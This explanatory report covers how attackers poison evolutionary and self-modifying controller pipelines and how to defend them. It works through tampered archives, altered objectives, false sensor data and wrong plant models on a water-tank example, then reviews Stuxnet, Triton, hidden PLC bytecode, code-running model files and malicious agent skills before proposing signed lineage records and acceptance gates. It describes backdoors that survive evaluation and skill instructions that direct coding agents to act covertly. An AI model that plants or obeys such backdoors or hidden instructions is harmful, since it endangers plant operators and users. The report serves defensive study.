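# Poisoning of evolutionary training pipelines: tampered programs, objectives, sensor data and models, and the defences against each

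## How an evolving controller is trained and where it can be attacked

A controller is a program that reads sensors and sets valves, motors or other actuators so that a physical process, the plant, behaves as its operators want. Engineers write most controllers by hand, but some come from evolutionary search, a loop that makes variants of stored programs, scores them, and keeps some as parents of the next round. Each competing program is called a candidate, its score is its fitness, and the archive stores past candidates and their scores. A self-modifying controller replaces parts of its own program while in operation, based on measured performance.

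The winning program in such a system is whichever one scored best on the material the loop had to work with, rather than one a person wrote. An attacker who corrupts that material can therefore change the controller without directly altering the program that runs the plant. Poisoning is the deliberate corruption of what a system learns from so that the resulting system serves the attacker. The attacker can corrupt the archive, the objective (the written specification of good performance), the sensor readings, or the models the search relies on.

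### The loop, on a water tank

Take a tank one metre deep. A pump draws off 2 litres a minute, and the controller sets the inflow. The operators want the level at 50 cm. Each candidate is a short rule that turns a level reading into an inflow, for example

inflow = 2 + 0.1 × (50 − reading).

At 50 cm this rule supplies exactly what the pump removes. Below 50 it supplies more, above 50 less. The search is free to change the numbers or the form of the rule. The evaluator, the code that applies the objective, runs a candidate for ten minutes, takes one reading a second, and computes

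fitness = −Σ |reading − 50|.

A candidate that stays at 50 cm throughout scores 0, and one that stays at 53 cm throughout scores −1,800. One round of the search goes as follows.

1. Load parents from the archive, with a preference for high scores.
2. Vary them: change an instruction or a number, splice two parents together, or have a language model (the proposer model) rewrite part of the code.
3. Run each variant on the tank itself or on a plant model, a simulation or learned predictor of the tank.
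4. Score each run.
5. Store the winners in the archive with their scores.

After enough rounds, the operators deploy the best candidate. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a general form of the algorithm that uses the fitness function twice per round, once to pick parents and once to pick survivors. A false score can therefore affect both choices.

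*EvoSignal* (2026) follows the same steps to evolve programs that choose the phases of traffic lights. It starts from 11 programs and runs 200 rounds. In each round, it takes a parent program from a database, puts the parent's code and measured results into a prompt, applies the edits that a language model returns, and runs the new program in a traffic simulator. The database stores each program's code, parent and scores. After the last round, the best program runs unchanged, without a language model.

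Other searches test candidates on the plant itself. In *Drag reduction of a car model by linear genetic programming control*, Li, Noack and colleagues (2016) evolved rules for pulsing air jets at the rear edges of a model car in a wind tunnel. They tested each candidate for ten seconds, with 50 candidates per generation, and ran about five generations in less than two hours. Because the same rule could score differently from run to run, they retested the best five of each generation five times. The resulting rule cut drag by about 22%.

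### Why candidates are bytecode or generated code

Random edits to source code usually produce programs that do not compile, and a program that cannot run cannot earn a useful score. *Flight of the FINCH through the Java Wilderness* (Orlov and Sipper, 2011) gives this as a reason to evolve Java bytecode instead. Bytecode is the compact set of instructions that a compiler produces from a program and an interpreter then executes. The paper's system, FINCH, swaps sections of bytecode between two parents only when the result leaves the right types of value in the right places. The Java interpreter also verifies bytecode before running it and rejects type mismatches and reads of empty storage. This check covers only the form of the code, so it would accept a well-formed instruction to flood the tank.

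The wind-tunnel rules had a still barer format. Li and colleagues coded each instruction as four integers: two for the inputs, one for the operation and one for the register (a numbered storage slot) that receives the result. A whole control law was a table of 5 to 30 such rows. With N_r registers, of which N_c hold write-protected constants, N_o operations and N_i instructions, the number of possible tables is

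[N_r × N_r × N_o × (N_r − N_c)]^N_i.

Their small worked example has six registers, two constants, five operations and five instructions, which gives 720⁵, or about 1.9 × 10¹⁴, possible programs. Mutating a program in this format only requires changing an integer, though the result is tedious to read. Low-level code also runs fast, which matters because the search must execute every candidate to score it. The approach is still in use. In *Image classification by evolving bytecode*, Pike (2025) got steady gains at recognising handwritten digits by randomly mutating the bytecode of a purpose-built virtual machine.

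Language models changed the trade-off, because their edits to source code usually run. In *Code Evolution for Control*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) evolved a 59-line Python program for a simulated lunar lander. It landed successfully in 70% of trials, against 60% for a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, though its average reward was lower (143.6 against 214). They argue for code because an engineer can read 59 lines but not some 10,000 network parameters. This advantage applies much less to the archive of programs behind the final one, which can be too large for anyone to read. AlphaEvolve, Google's code-evolving system, accepts up to 100,000 programs in a single experiment, according to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*.

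### Four ways to spoil the tank

**An inserted candidate.** The attacker adds a program to the archive with a recorded fitness of 0. The program holds the tank at 50 cm as well as any honest candidate, but an extra branch opens the inlet fully on a date the attacker chose. This is a backdoor, harmful behaviour that appears only under the attacker's condition. Because 0 is a high score, the program is often chosen as a parent, and its offspring inherit the branch. Retesting would correct a false score, but it would not expose the branch, which never runs in a ten-minute trial and so does not lower the program's fitness. Evolved programs already contain many instructions that have no effect on the output. Li and colleagues describe such instructions as normal in their method, and even useful, because they absorb mutations that would otherwise break working code.

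The attacker needs write access to storage, or to something that feeds it. *TurboEvolve* (2026), which describes a system that can start its search from a pool of existing programs, warns that seeds from outside sources may contain backdoors, which the loop then propagates or refines. An attacker can also submit false scores. Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent* explains that customers of the commercial AlphaEvolve build and run the evaluator themselves and send the scores back. Each submission must carry a token showing which worker holds the program, which prevents two workers from scoring the same program but does not verify the score. In systems of this kind, a stored program can do harm without becoming a parent, because the database also supplies examples for later prompts.

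**A changed target.** The attacker edits the objective from 50 to 80. A candidate that holds 50 cm now scores −18,000, and the search moves, quite correctly, towards programs that hold 80. One of them is

inflow = 5 + 0.1 × (50 − reading),

which balances the pump at exactly 80 cm. The number 80 appears nowhere in it, and a reviewer who looks for the target will find a reassuring 50.

Tampering with the objective takes write access to the configuration but hardly any knowledge of control, and the edit can be tiny. *EvoSignal* guides its search with weights for travel time, queue length and waiting time, and changes them from 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 to 0.48, 0.48 and 0.04 to obtain a program with different priorities. AlphaEvolve always maximises, so a customer who wants to minimise a measurement has to submit its negative. If an attacker deletes the minus sign, the search favours programs that increase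 the measurement.

If the sensor reads 10 cm low, it shows 50 cm when the true level is 60. The rule then supplies 2 litres a minute and the tank stays at 60, even though the program is correct and has not been altered. If the evaluator uses the same sensor, fitness also stays near 0, so the score does not reveal the fault.

Here the attacker needs write access to one sensor channel, through the network link, the calibration setting or the probe itself. *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (Teixeira, Shames and colleagues, 2012) classifies attackers on control systems by what they know about the system, which data they can read and which data they can alter. Adding a crude constant offset requires only the ability to alter data. To avoid triggering an alarm, the attacker must also know how strongly the offset will affect the plant and the alarm signal, but need not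 read any live data.

**A plant model with the wrong outflow.** Suppose the search runs on a simulation in which the pump draws 3 litres a minute instead of 2. It returns

inflow = 3 + 0.1 × (50 − reading),

which is perfect in the simulation. On the real tank this rule settles at 60 cm, where it supplies 2 litres. A candidate that added up its past errors and corrected for them would find its way back to 50, but in the simulation that extra machinery earns no points, so the search has no pressure to keep it.

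The attacker needs access to whoever builds, trains or distributes the model, or to the channel that delivers it. The proposer model, which writes the code, is another such target, and operators don't always choose it. Customers who name no model for an AlphaEvolve experiment get Google's default, which changed three times between June and October 2026.

### Faults that end and faults that descendants inherit

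Some of this damage stops when the attack stops. Teixeira and colleagues staged a sensor attack on a laboratory rig of four connected water tanks, run by a conventional controller, not an evolved one. From about 70 seconds into the run, they fed a slowly growing bias into one pump command and one level reading, without changing the controller's program. A tank overflowed at about 225 seconds without triggering an alarm. They then withdrew the bias, and the levels returned to their set points by about 350 seconds.

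A system that keeps what it learns offers no such guarantee. Dong and colleagues write the difference as an update rule. Let s_t be everything the system carries from one round to the next, including its archive, and let u_t be a proposed change. An admission test G returns 1 or 0, and Φ applies the change:

s_{t+1} = Φ(s_t, u_t) if G(u_t; s_t) = 1, and s_{t+1} = s_t otherwise.

Anything that passes G once becomes part of the state from which all later proposals come, and restarting the running program does not remove it. In *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in agents built on language models. A reset clears a compromise from a static agent, but the compromise can survive in the weights, memory or tools of a self-evolving one. They did not study plant controllers, but an archive of programs also persists through a reset.

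In the tank example, resetting the target to 50 cm does not undo the second attack. The deployed program still holds the level at 80 cm. The archive is full of programs that earned excellent scores under the false target, and they will keep outranking programs scored against the correct one unless someone recomputes their scores. Their ancestors from before the attack may also have been deleted. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) describes how AlphaEvolve's database ranks programs by score and diversity and deletes some when it is full.

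Even a sensor fault can change the program if the search runs during the fault. If the tank drains through a hole instead of a pump, outflow grows with the square root of the level, from 2 litres a minute at 50 cm to 2.19 at 60 cm. When the sensor reads 10 cm low, the search raises the first number in the rule from 2 to 2.19, because that keeps the reading at 50 cm. After the sensor is repaired, this program holds the tank at about 51.6 cm. The error is small, but it is now in the code that the next generation starts from.

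How long inherited code lasts depends on the search. In *Self-Evolving Scientific Agent Designs Physically Reasoned White-Box Fluid Control* (2026), the first program moves a jointed body by a travelling wave. The version selected at the seventh iteration adds steering and several corrections but still uses that wave as its base. Useful code persists because later code depends on it, and a backdoor built into useful code would presumably persist too.

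### Hashes and digital signatures

A cryptographic hash is one of two standard tools for checking whether a stored file has changed. It is a short fingerprint that a public formula computes from the file. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one instruction gives a completely different one, and if the formula is sound, there is no practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. An operator who recorded the tank program's hash last week can recompute it today and compare the two, but the check is useless if the attacker could also have changed the recorded hash.

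A digital signature closes that gap. The signer holds a secret key, publishes a matching public key, and computes the signature from the file's hash and the secret key. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature belongs to that file. An attacker who alters the file can compute a new hash but cannot produce a new valid signature without the secret key. A valid signature therefore shows that the secret key was used on exactly this file, but not that the program is any good. If a machine signs every winner automatically, it also signs the program evolved towards 80 cm. An evolving system produces new files in every round, so somebody has to decide which ones to sign and where to keep the secret key.

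### Which systems fit the description

Evolved controllers are the closest match. Researchers have used genetic programming, which evolves programs by mutation and crossover, to design controllers since the method began, according to *Trustworthy AI for Process Automation on a Chylla-Haase Polymerization Reactor* (2021), which applies it to a chemical reactor. Recent work uses language models for the variation step, as in *EvoSignal* and *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (2026). In the latter, coding agents search among explicit programs for controlling fluid flow. Many of these controllers stop evolving before they are deployed. In *Closed-loop separation control over a sharp edge ramp using Genetic Programming* (2015), the experimenters can disconnect the learning loop once they have the best control law. After that, a false sensor reading can mislead the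 program but not change it, whereas a self-modifying controller never stops evolving, so false readings can still alter its program.

Code-evolving search is already used in production, mostly for software and hardware design rather than physical plants. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports a circuit that went into the company's next generation of AI chips, new cache replacement policies, and a housekeeping rule for the Spanner database that cut excess writing to storage by 20%. Such results run for years inside systems that other people depend on, and they are produced by the same kind of archive, evaluator and proposer model as the tank program.

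Self-modifying agents, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, apply the loop to their own code. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) poisoned such agents through the test tasks alone.

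## Case reports and audits: altered programs in industrial controllers and model files

Engineers wrote the control programs in every industrial case below, and none came from an evolutionary search. The cases are still relevant to the first way of attacking an evolving system, altering or inserting a program, because the attackers changed compiled code that hardly anyone could read, and real plants kept running it. The evidence from model files and code marketplaces is different because researchers have counted malicious entries as well as described them.

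### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, attacked the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. It targeted programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small industrial computers that repeatedly run a control program. Engineers write programs for Siemens PLCs in Step 7, Windows software that compiles them to MC7 bytecode and sends them to the controller in blocks. Block OB1 is the main program. OB35 runs every 100 milliseconds and can hold logic that must react quickly to danger.

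All traffic between Step 7 and the controller passes through one library file. According to Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier*, Stuxnet replaced this file with its own version, which forwarded calls to 93 of the library's 109 functions to the original file and intercepted calls to the other 16, including those that read, write and list blocks. It then looked for a controller connected to at least 33 frequency converters (devices that set the speed of a motor) from two particular manufacturers. When it found one, it wrote its own compiled blocks to the controller and inserted a few instructions ahead of the engineers' code in OB1 and OB35.

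An engineer who read OB1 back from the controller received a clean copy, because the false library stripped out the additions on the way. The library also left Stuxnet's blocks out of any listing and infected new versions of OB1 before writing them. A hash check run through that workstation would have passed, because it would have hashed the clean copy.

OMurchu (2010) described at least 70 pieces of binary data inside the false library, containing MC7 bytecode that his team had to convert back into readable code. After converting all of it, they were still unsure what it did in the physical world, because that depended on which machines were connected to the controller.

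One of Stuxnet's two attacks changed the speed of the centrifuges. The code first counted messages from the converters until they indicated about 13 days of operation between 807 and 1,210 Hz. It then raised the frequency to 1,410 Hz for 15 minutes. After about 27 more days of normal running, it dropped the frequency to 2 Hz and brought it back to 1,064 Hz over 50 minutes. During each attack it suspended the engineers' code, including any emergency shutdown logic in OB35. A ten-minute trial, like the one used to score candidates in the tank example, would have ended long before the first speed change.

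The other attack, on the valves, used a recording. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, analyses an early version of the code that someone had submitted to a malware-scanning service in November 2007. The code could wait about 30 days for the plant to settle. It then took 21 snapshots of the controller's inputs, one second apart, and closed the valves on most of the centrifuges, so that gas kept flowing in but could not get out. Meanwhile, it played the snapshots back as if they were live readings.

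The attacked controller belonged to the plant's protection system, so the replay sent false readings to the safety logic as well as to people. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) explains that the 21-second recording ran in a loop and reached both the operators' screens and any software alarms. The engineers' program kept running on these false inputs, but its commands no longer reached the valves. Separate pressure controllers could still have opened the relief valves. Langner infers, with some uncertainty, that the attackers prevented this by altering the calibration of the pressure sensors so that any pressure would register as normal.

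Accounts differ on whether the speed attack also used a replay. The *Dossier* describes Stuxnet recording the normal frequencies and playing them back to the monitoring software through the false library. Langner calls a replay in this attack a common misconception, and says the controller stopped updating its memory when the engineers' code stopped, so a display would have shown the last normal speed. In both accounts, the plant would have appeared to the operators to be running normally.

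A self-modifying controller in the same position would have learned from the recording. Each candidate would have received the same 21 seconds of healthy readings whatever it did to the valves, so a fitness score computed from those readings could not have separated good candidates from dangerous ones. This is an extrapolation, as nothing at Natanz was learning. It is also uncertain how much physical damage Stuxnet did. Langner points out that nobody has published how many controllers it infected, and that the plant's troubles in 2009 could in theory have had another cause.

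### Triton

A safety controller is a separate PLC that shuts a process down when conditions become dangerous. The malware known as Triton, Trisis or HatMan attacked one such controller, Schneider Electric's Triconex Tricon. *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), reconstructs the attack from the recovered files.

1. From a computer on the safety network, a script contacted the controller over the protocol that the engineering software uses. The protocol required no authentication.
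2. The script added a program to the controller's list of programs. It looked like any other compiled program for that machine.
3. When the controller ran it, the program exploited a system call that failed to check the memory addresses it received, and so gained the privileges of the firmware, the controller's built-in operating software.
4. It copied an implant into the part of memory that holds the running firmware, disabled a check that compares this memory with the permanent copy, and redirected one network command to the implant.
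5. The script overwrote the added program with one that does nothing.

After that, anyone on the safety network could read or change the controller's memory and run code on it. The only trace in the program list was an empty program. The check in step 4 is the part most relevant to designers of evolving systems. It compared the running code with a trusted copy, which was a sound idea, but it ran in memory that the attacker could write to.

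The implant was stored only in working memory, so a full reset would have removed it. But Cisco's *How does Triton attack Triconex industrial safety systems* notes that downloading a new program does not wipe this memory and that plants almost never restart their safety controllers. An operator could therefore have reinstalled a clean control program without removing the implant.

A physical key switch on the controller offered partial protection. The script checked that the switch was set to allow programming before adding anything, but once installed, the implant accepted commands in every switch position. Later Triconex models require signed programs. CISA considers this a stop-gap at best, because the signing certificates are stored on the programming workstation, which an attacker of this kind already controls.

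### Rockwell's two copies of the program

Stuxnet hid its code by tampering with the engineer's workstation. In 2022, *Hiding Code on Rockwell Automation PLCs*, by Team82 at the security company Claroty, showed that attackers could also hide code by tampering with Rockwell's Logix controllers themselves.

Rockwell's engineering software compiles the engineer's source text to bytecode, and the controller stores both. It runs the bytecode and keeps the text so that people can read the program later. Because the two are stored in separate places in memory, an attacker able to write to the controller could change the bytecode and leave the text unchanged. An engineer who then connected would see the familiar program, with no sign that the controller was running something else. This flaw, CVE-2022-1161 (a CVE number identifies a publicly catalogued vulnerability), received the maximum severity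 score of 10.

An attacker could gain write access through an older flaw, CVE-2021-22681, in which a secret key built into the products let other software pass itself off as Rockwell's. Team82 also found a flaw in the workstation software, CVE-2022-1159, that let an attacker with administrator rights insert code during compilation. In both cases, the program text shows no sign of the change. In a demonstration that did not target a working plant, the researchers changed process variables while the text showed the original values.

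Rockwell responded with a tool that compares the program on the controller with the one the engineer downloaded. Rockwell Automation's *Logix Controllers May Allow for Unauthorized Code Injection* (2022), last revised in April 2026, lists 18 affected product families and still marks the flaw as not corrected. The comparison tool needs recent software, one of the newer controller families and a workstation that the attacker has not reached. Owners of older models have to recompile and reload their programs, set the mode switch to Run and watch the change log.

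For evolved controllers, the value of such a comparison depends on what the search varies. A system like *EvoSignal*, whose language model writes source code, can recompile the stored source and check that the result matches what is running. Bytecode evolved directly, as in FINCH, has no source code, so it can only be compared with a trusted record of the same bytecode. The check then depends entirely on how that record is kept.

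### Altered project files in 2026

Attackers can alter a controller's program without a technique as sophisticated as hidden bytecode. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), issued jointly with six other US agencies and updated in July, describes attackers who used the manufacturers' own programming software to connect to PLCs exposed to the internet. They copied the project files, which hold the control logic and settings, then modified or deleted logic on the controllers. Victims included water, energy and local government organisations, and some suffered disruption and financial loss.

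At one site, the new file kept the logic that later stages of the process relied on but added instructions that overrode the ones keeping the plant within safe limits. This file resembles the inserted candidate in the tank example. The attackers also changed Add-On Instructions, modules that an engineer writes once and reuses in many places, so altering one can affect every program that uses it. Other changes disabled shutdown and alarm logic or falsified the operators' displays.

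The agencies advise owners to compare running programs with known good logic, and to check a backup for malicious logic before restoring it. The second check is much harder with an evolving controller, because its archive is both the backup and the source of parents for new programs, and may be too large to read.

It is less clear whether anyone has used the Rockwell mismatch in an attack. Rockwell's advisory covers both that flaw and the older key flaw, and lists no known exploitation. Tenable's *Coordinated "cyberattack" on U.S. water utilities* reports that CISA added the key flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities in March 2026, after attacks by Iranian-affiliated groups. Attackers have therefore used the access that the key flaw gives, but this is not evidence that anyone used it to hide bytecode.

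### Files that run code when opened

In the industrial cases, the attacker had to get a program onto a machine that would run it. Some machine learning file formats remove that step, because loading the file runs code.

Pickle is Python's standard format for saving an object and rebuilding it later. A pickle file is a list of instructions for a small stack machine inside the Python interpreter. Some instructions push values onto the stack. Others look up a function by name and call it with those values, because Python can rebuild many kinds of object only by calling a function. The ordinary loader will call whatever function the file names, including one that runs operating-system commands, before it returns the object to the program.

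This affects evolutionary search directly. DEAP, a widely used Python library for evolutionary computation, documents pickle as the way to save a population and resume the run later. An attacker who can write to such a file doesn't need to insert a high-fitness candidate, or any candidate, because loading the file can run the attacker's code.

Some defences also fail because of the order in which Python executes a pickle's instructions. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs described two models on Hugging Face, the largest public model repository, whose pickles were deliberately broken. The harmful instructions came before the damaged part, so Python ran them before reporting an error. Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged either file.

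PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, saves models as pickles too. Its restricted loader accepts only the operations needed to rebuild weights, the numbers a model has learned. Version 2.6, released in January 2025, made this loader the default and fixed CVE-2025-32434, a flaw that let a crafted file run code despite the restriction. Version 2.10, released a year later, fixed CVE-2026-24747, another flaw in the restricted loader, which could corrupt memory.

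Keras, another such library, has its own version of the problem. A Keras model is a stack of layers, and a Lambda layer is one that applies any Python function the author likes. To save it, Keras stores the function's compiled bytecode in the model file, and a program that loads and uses the model ends up executing that bytecode. Keras 3 refuses such layers by default, a setting called safe mode. In 2025 researchers got round it more than once:

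- With CVE-2025-1550, a model's configuration could name arbitrary Python functions for Keras to call, and no Lambda layer was necessary. Version 3.9 restricted this.
- CVE-2025-8747 got past that restriction by misusing functions that belong to Keras itself. Version 3.11 closed it.
- CVE-2025-9905 concerned the older HDF5 file format, for which Keras silently ignored the safe-mode setting. Version 3.11.3 fixed it.

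An operator who loads archived models with an old version of either library still has these holes, whatever the current version does.

Attackers also use compiled Python to make their code harder to read. Python saves a module's bytecode in a .pyc file and can run that file without the source. Triton's communication tools came in this form, and CISA suggests that the aim may have been to obscure their purpose. In 2023 ReversingLabs found a package called fshec2 on PyPI, the public Python package index, with its malicious functions in a .pyc file and only a harmless-looking loader in readable source. Scanners that examined only source text could not detect those functions. They would also miss malicious code in an archive that stores only compiled candidates.

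### What a bytecode verifier checks

A verifier examines bytecode before an interpreter runs it. Java's verifier is the best known, and FINCH depends on it. An example is the tank rule, inflow = 2 + 0.1 × (50 − reading), compiled for a simple stack machine. The number on the right is the stack depth after each instruction.

```
push 2           1
push 0.1         2
push 50          3
push reading     4
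subtract         3
multiply         2
add              1
store inflow     0
```

The verifier follows every path through the code without running it and checks that each instruction will have what it needs. Types must match, so "multiply" must have two numbers rather than, for example, a number and a piece of text. The stack must never run empty or overflow, and where two paths meet, their stack contents must be compatible. Every jump must land at the start of an instruction inside the same routine.

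These rules protect the interpreter from malformed code, which could otherwise read memory that does not belong to it or crash the machine. Python has no such verifier for its own bytecode, which is one reason its documentation warns against loading compiled code from untrusted sources.

Changing "push 50" to "push 110" leaves the types and stack depths the same, and the program has no jumps, so it passes. But under the new rule, the inflow would match the pump's outflow only at a depth of 110 cm, and the tank is one metre deep. When the tank is full, the rule still supplies 3 litres a minute while the pump removes 2, so the tank overflows. An engineer can work out the limits of a rule this short by hand, but no general method can settle every such question for longer programs with loops and stored values.

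### Formats that hold only data

The direct remedy for pickles is a format that contains no instructions. Safetensors, which Hugging Face developed, is the common one for model weights. The first eight bytes give the length of a header, which lists each array of numbers by name, with its type, dimensions and position in the file. The numbers follow the header. The loader copies them into memory and never looks up or calls a function named in the file. A bug in the loader could still make a file unsafe to load, but the format itself has no feature for running code.

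This remedy protects only the loading step. The weights can still encode a backdoor, and a model repository may also include Python files that the user has to run. For an evolving controller, the remedy is also incomplete in principle, because each candidate is a program that someone must eventually run.

The designer can choose how much the program can express. The wind-tunnel rules of Li and colleagues, written as rows of four integers, could express only arithmetic. A poisoned candidate in that format could pulse the air jets badly, but it could not open a file or contact a server, because no row of integers stood for either action. A candidate in unrestricted Python can do both. Storing evolved rules as tables for a small interpreter therefore removes a class of attacks on the surrounding computer, but it does not protect the tank.

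### Counting malicious entries

Stuxnet and Triton became public because something went wrong for the attackers. The first Stuxnet variant entered a malware database in 2007, but nobody recognised it at the time, and Langner thinks it might never have come to light without the more conspicuous version that followed. Triton was discovered after an error in its own code triggered a shutdown in August 2017, according to the lecture notes OT Security Notes (2026). Attacks without such mistakes are missing from the record, and nobody knows how many controllers were never attacked, so an attack rate cannot be calculated from these cases.

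Audits of public marketplaces know how many items they examined, so they can report rates. The best-studied marketplaces offer skills, which are packages of written instructions and helper scripts that a coding agent (a language model that carries out programming tasks) loads when it needs them. Skills normally run with the user's full privileges. People publish skills rather than evolve them, but a marketplace resembles an archive because it stores reusable programs from many contributors and agents choose among them by relevance.

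Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, collected 98,380 skills from two community registries in January 2026. A search for suspicious patterns left 4,287 candidates. The researchers ran each one in an isolated container with fake passwords as bait, and 762 behaved suspiciously. Two reviewers examined all 762 and agreed that 157 were deliberately malicious, or 0.16% of the collection. One was a calculator that also gave an outsider remote control of the user's computer. The registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

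Later audits used different registries and methods. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) used a small language model to pick out the passages most likely to act as commands and a larger one to judge them. *MalSkills* (2026) covered seven registries and flagged 620 skills, of which manual review confirmed 400. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a higher figure from Cisco, more than 800 malicious skills in a single registry, ClawHub.

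| Audit | Skills examined | Confirmed malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 in two registries | 157 | 0.16% |
| Etteib and colleagues | about 134,000 in three marketplaces | 131 | 0.10% |
| *MalSkills* | 150,108 in seven registries | 400 | 0.27% |
| Cisco, cited in *SKILLLITE* | ClawHub only | over 800 | roughly 20% |

The shares differ by a factor of up to 200, probably in large part because of a few very active attackers. Liu and colleagues traced 54.1% of the malicious skills they found to one actor. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 607 used the same trick, a harmless-looking task with instructions for the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite first. Copies also inflate the counts. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), which confirmed 76 malicious skills, counts a skill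 again if it is republished under a new name. One campaign can multiply a registry's rate of malicious uploads within days, so these percentages are not sensible estimates of the chance that a given archive is poisoned.

They are also lower bounds. Liu and colleagues re-examined a sample of 413 of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed, and found that about 1.9% were attacks that needed several sessions to unfold. At that rate, the audit missed nearly 80 attacks among the 4,130, about half the number it confirmed. A further 93.2% of the sample contained dormant triggers that had not fired within the 60-second test. The researchers do not count these as malicious, and many may be innocent, but the test could not show which. They also did not run any of the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern.

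Scanners that only look for suspicious features instead tend to raise false alarms. Protect AI, a company that scans Hugging Face, reported in April 2025 that it had examined 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues across 51,700 models. These are warnings, so the total is not a count of attacks. Most may not be attacks, judging by a similar search of skills, in which Liu and colleagues confirmed only 3.7% of the candidates they had flagged by pattern matching. A defender who screens an evolving archive this way can expect to spend most of the effort on false alarms.

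Of the 632 separate vulnerabilities that Liu and colleagues labelled in the 157 skills, 84.2% were in the written instructions and only 8.5% in executable code. A bytecode verifier would not detect those in the instructions. Where stored programs go into a language model's prompts, as in *EvoSignal*, a comment in an archived program could in principle act as an instruction too.

All these audits count entries at one moment. A registry can delete 157 skills and leave only the copies users have already installed, but deleting a poisoned candidate from an evolutionary archive leaves its offspring in place. Mutation may have rearranged the harmful branch in those offspring so that it no longer matches the original's hash. Measuring this persistence would require planting a known bad program in a running search and following its descendants, which neither case reports nor marketplace scans do.

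## Defences by design: signed programs and objectives the system cannot write to

A reliable record of each program's parents would let an operator find the mutated offspring of a poisoned program. Engineers can sign this record together with the program, so that nobody can alter either without detection. They can also keep the objective somewhere the evolving programs cannot write to. Both defences come from computer security, which mostly protects files that should stay the same, whereas an evolving archive changes every round.

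### A signed record for each candidate

Suppose the tank search produces a candidate c from two parents, p and q. A separate program, the signer, writes the record

r_c = (H(c), H(r_p), H(r_q), H(E), f, n).

H is a hash function, E is the evaluator including its objective, f is the fitness, and n is a serial number that goes up by one with each record. The signer signs the record r_c with a secret key, and the archive stores the candidate, the record and the signature together. Before using a stored program, the loop recomputes its hash, compares it with the one in the record and checks the signature.

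H(c) reveals any change to the program. Because the score f is part of the signed record, an attacker cannot raise a stored score from −1,800 to 0. H(E) ties the score to the evaluator that produced it. If an operator discovers that the target was 80 cm for a week, they can use the records to find every score from that week's evaluator, then recompute those scores or discard the programs.

The parent hashes link the records into a family tree. Git, a version-control system, works similarly. As Gui (2026) explains in *Coding or Cheating?*, each commit (a snapshot of a project) contains the hashes of its parent commits. Changing an old commit changes its hash, so later commits no longer point to it. An operator who discovers a poisoned candidate can follow the family tree's links forward and quarantine every descendant, however much mutation has altered it.

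When a language model writes the variants, earlier programs can influence a new one even if it inherits no code from them. In *Evolution Under Fire* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), each new program inherits code from one parent, but the model that edits that code may read results from any earlier program. To trace that influence, the record would have to list everything the model read.

The signer has to run outside the evolving process, because a candidate that could use the key could sign itself. It should refuse any candidate whose parents lack valid records. The loop has to check signatures whenever it picks a parent or adds a program to a prompt, as well as at deployment. Otherwise an unsigned program could produce offspring for a hundred rounds, and the signer would sign them as legitimate winners.

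### What a valid signature leaves open

Signing gives no protection against an attacker who has stolen the key. Stuxnet's Windows drivers carried valid signatures in the names of two Taiwanese hardware companies, Realtek and JMicron, whose keys the attackers had presumably stolen. A hardware module that signs on request but never releases its key makes the key harder to steal, but an intruder on the machine that sends the requests can still obtain signatures.

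An attacker without the key can replay an old version. Suppose the tank's previous pump drew 3 litres a minute, and the operators signed the rule inflow = 3 + 0.1 × (50 − reading) for it. With today's 2-litre pump, this rule settles at 60 cm, but its signature is still valid. The serial number prevents the attack if the machine running the controller stores the highest number it has accepted and rejects anything lower. To return to an old program after a bad update, operators then have to sign it again under a new number.

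The archive needs a different rule because searches reuse old programs on purpose. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), every coding agent in the archive keeps some chance of becoming a parent. An attacker could restore last month's whole archive, or delete the best untampered programs from the current one, and every remaining signature would still be valid. The signer can make both attacks detectable by signing a hash of the complete list of records after each round, along with a serial number for that list.

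An attacker can also run an unsigned program by swapping the file after the loader verifies it on disk and before the loader reopens it to run. The loader can prevent this by reading the file into protected memory once, then verifying and running that copy.

These defences do not stop a harmful program whose score is genuine. The candidate with the hidden date branch holds the tank at 50 cm in every trial, so the signer signs it, and every field in its record is accurate.

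### Acceptance gates

An acceptance gate is a check outside the evolving program that a candidate must pass before the system stores or runs it. The test G in Dong and colleagues' update rule is this gate. Signing makes the gate's decision hard to forge, but the gate still has to reject the bad programs.

A simple gate for the tank would give each candidate rule a reading of 100 cm, the height of the rim, and reject any that supplied more than the 2 litres a minute the pump removes. It would catch the altered rule with 110 in place of 50, which supplies 3 litres a minute at that reading. The rule that evolved towards 80 cm would pass because it supplies nothing at that reading. The gate prevents one kind of overflow but does not check whether the tank holds the right level.

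The program with the date branch would also pass, unless the gate ran on the chosen date. Designers can remove that trigger by giving candidates no instruction for reading the clock. But a candidate that can store a number from one reading to the next can count its own steps, much as Stuxnet counted messages from the frequency converters. The output of a candidate with such memory depends on past readings as well as the present one, so a test of single readings no longer covers its behaviour.

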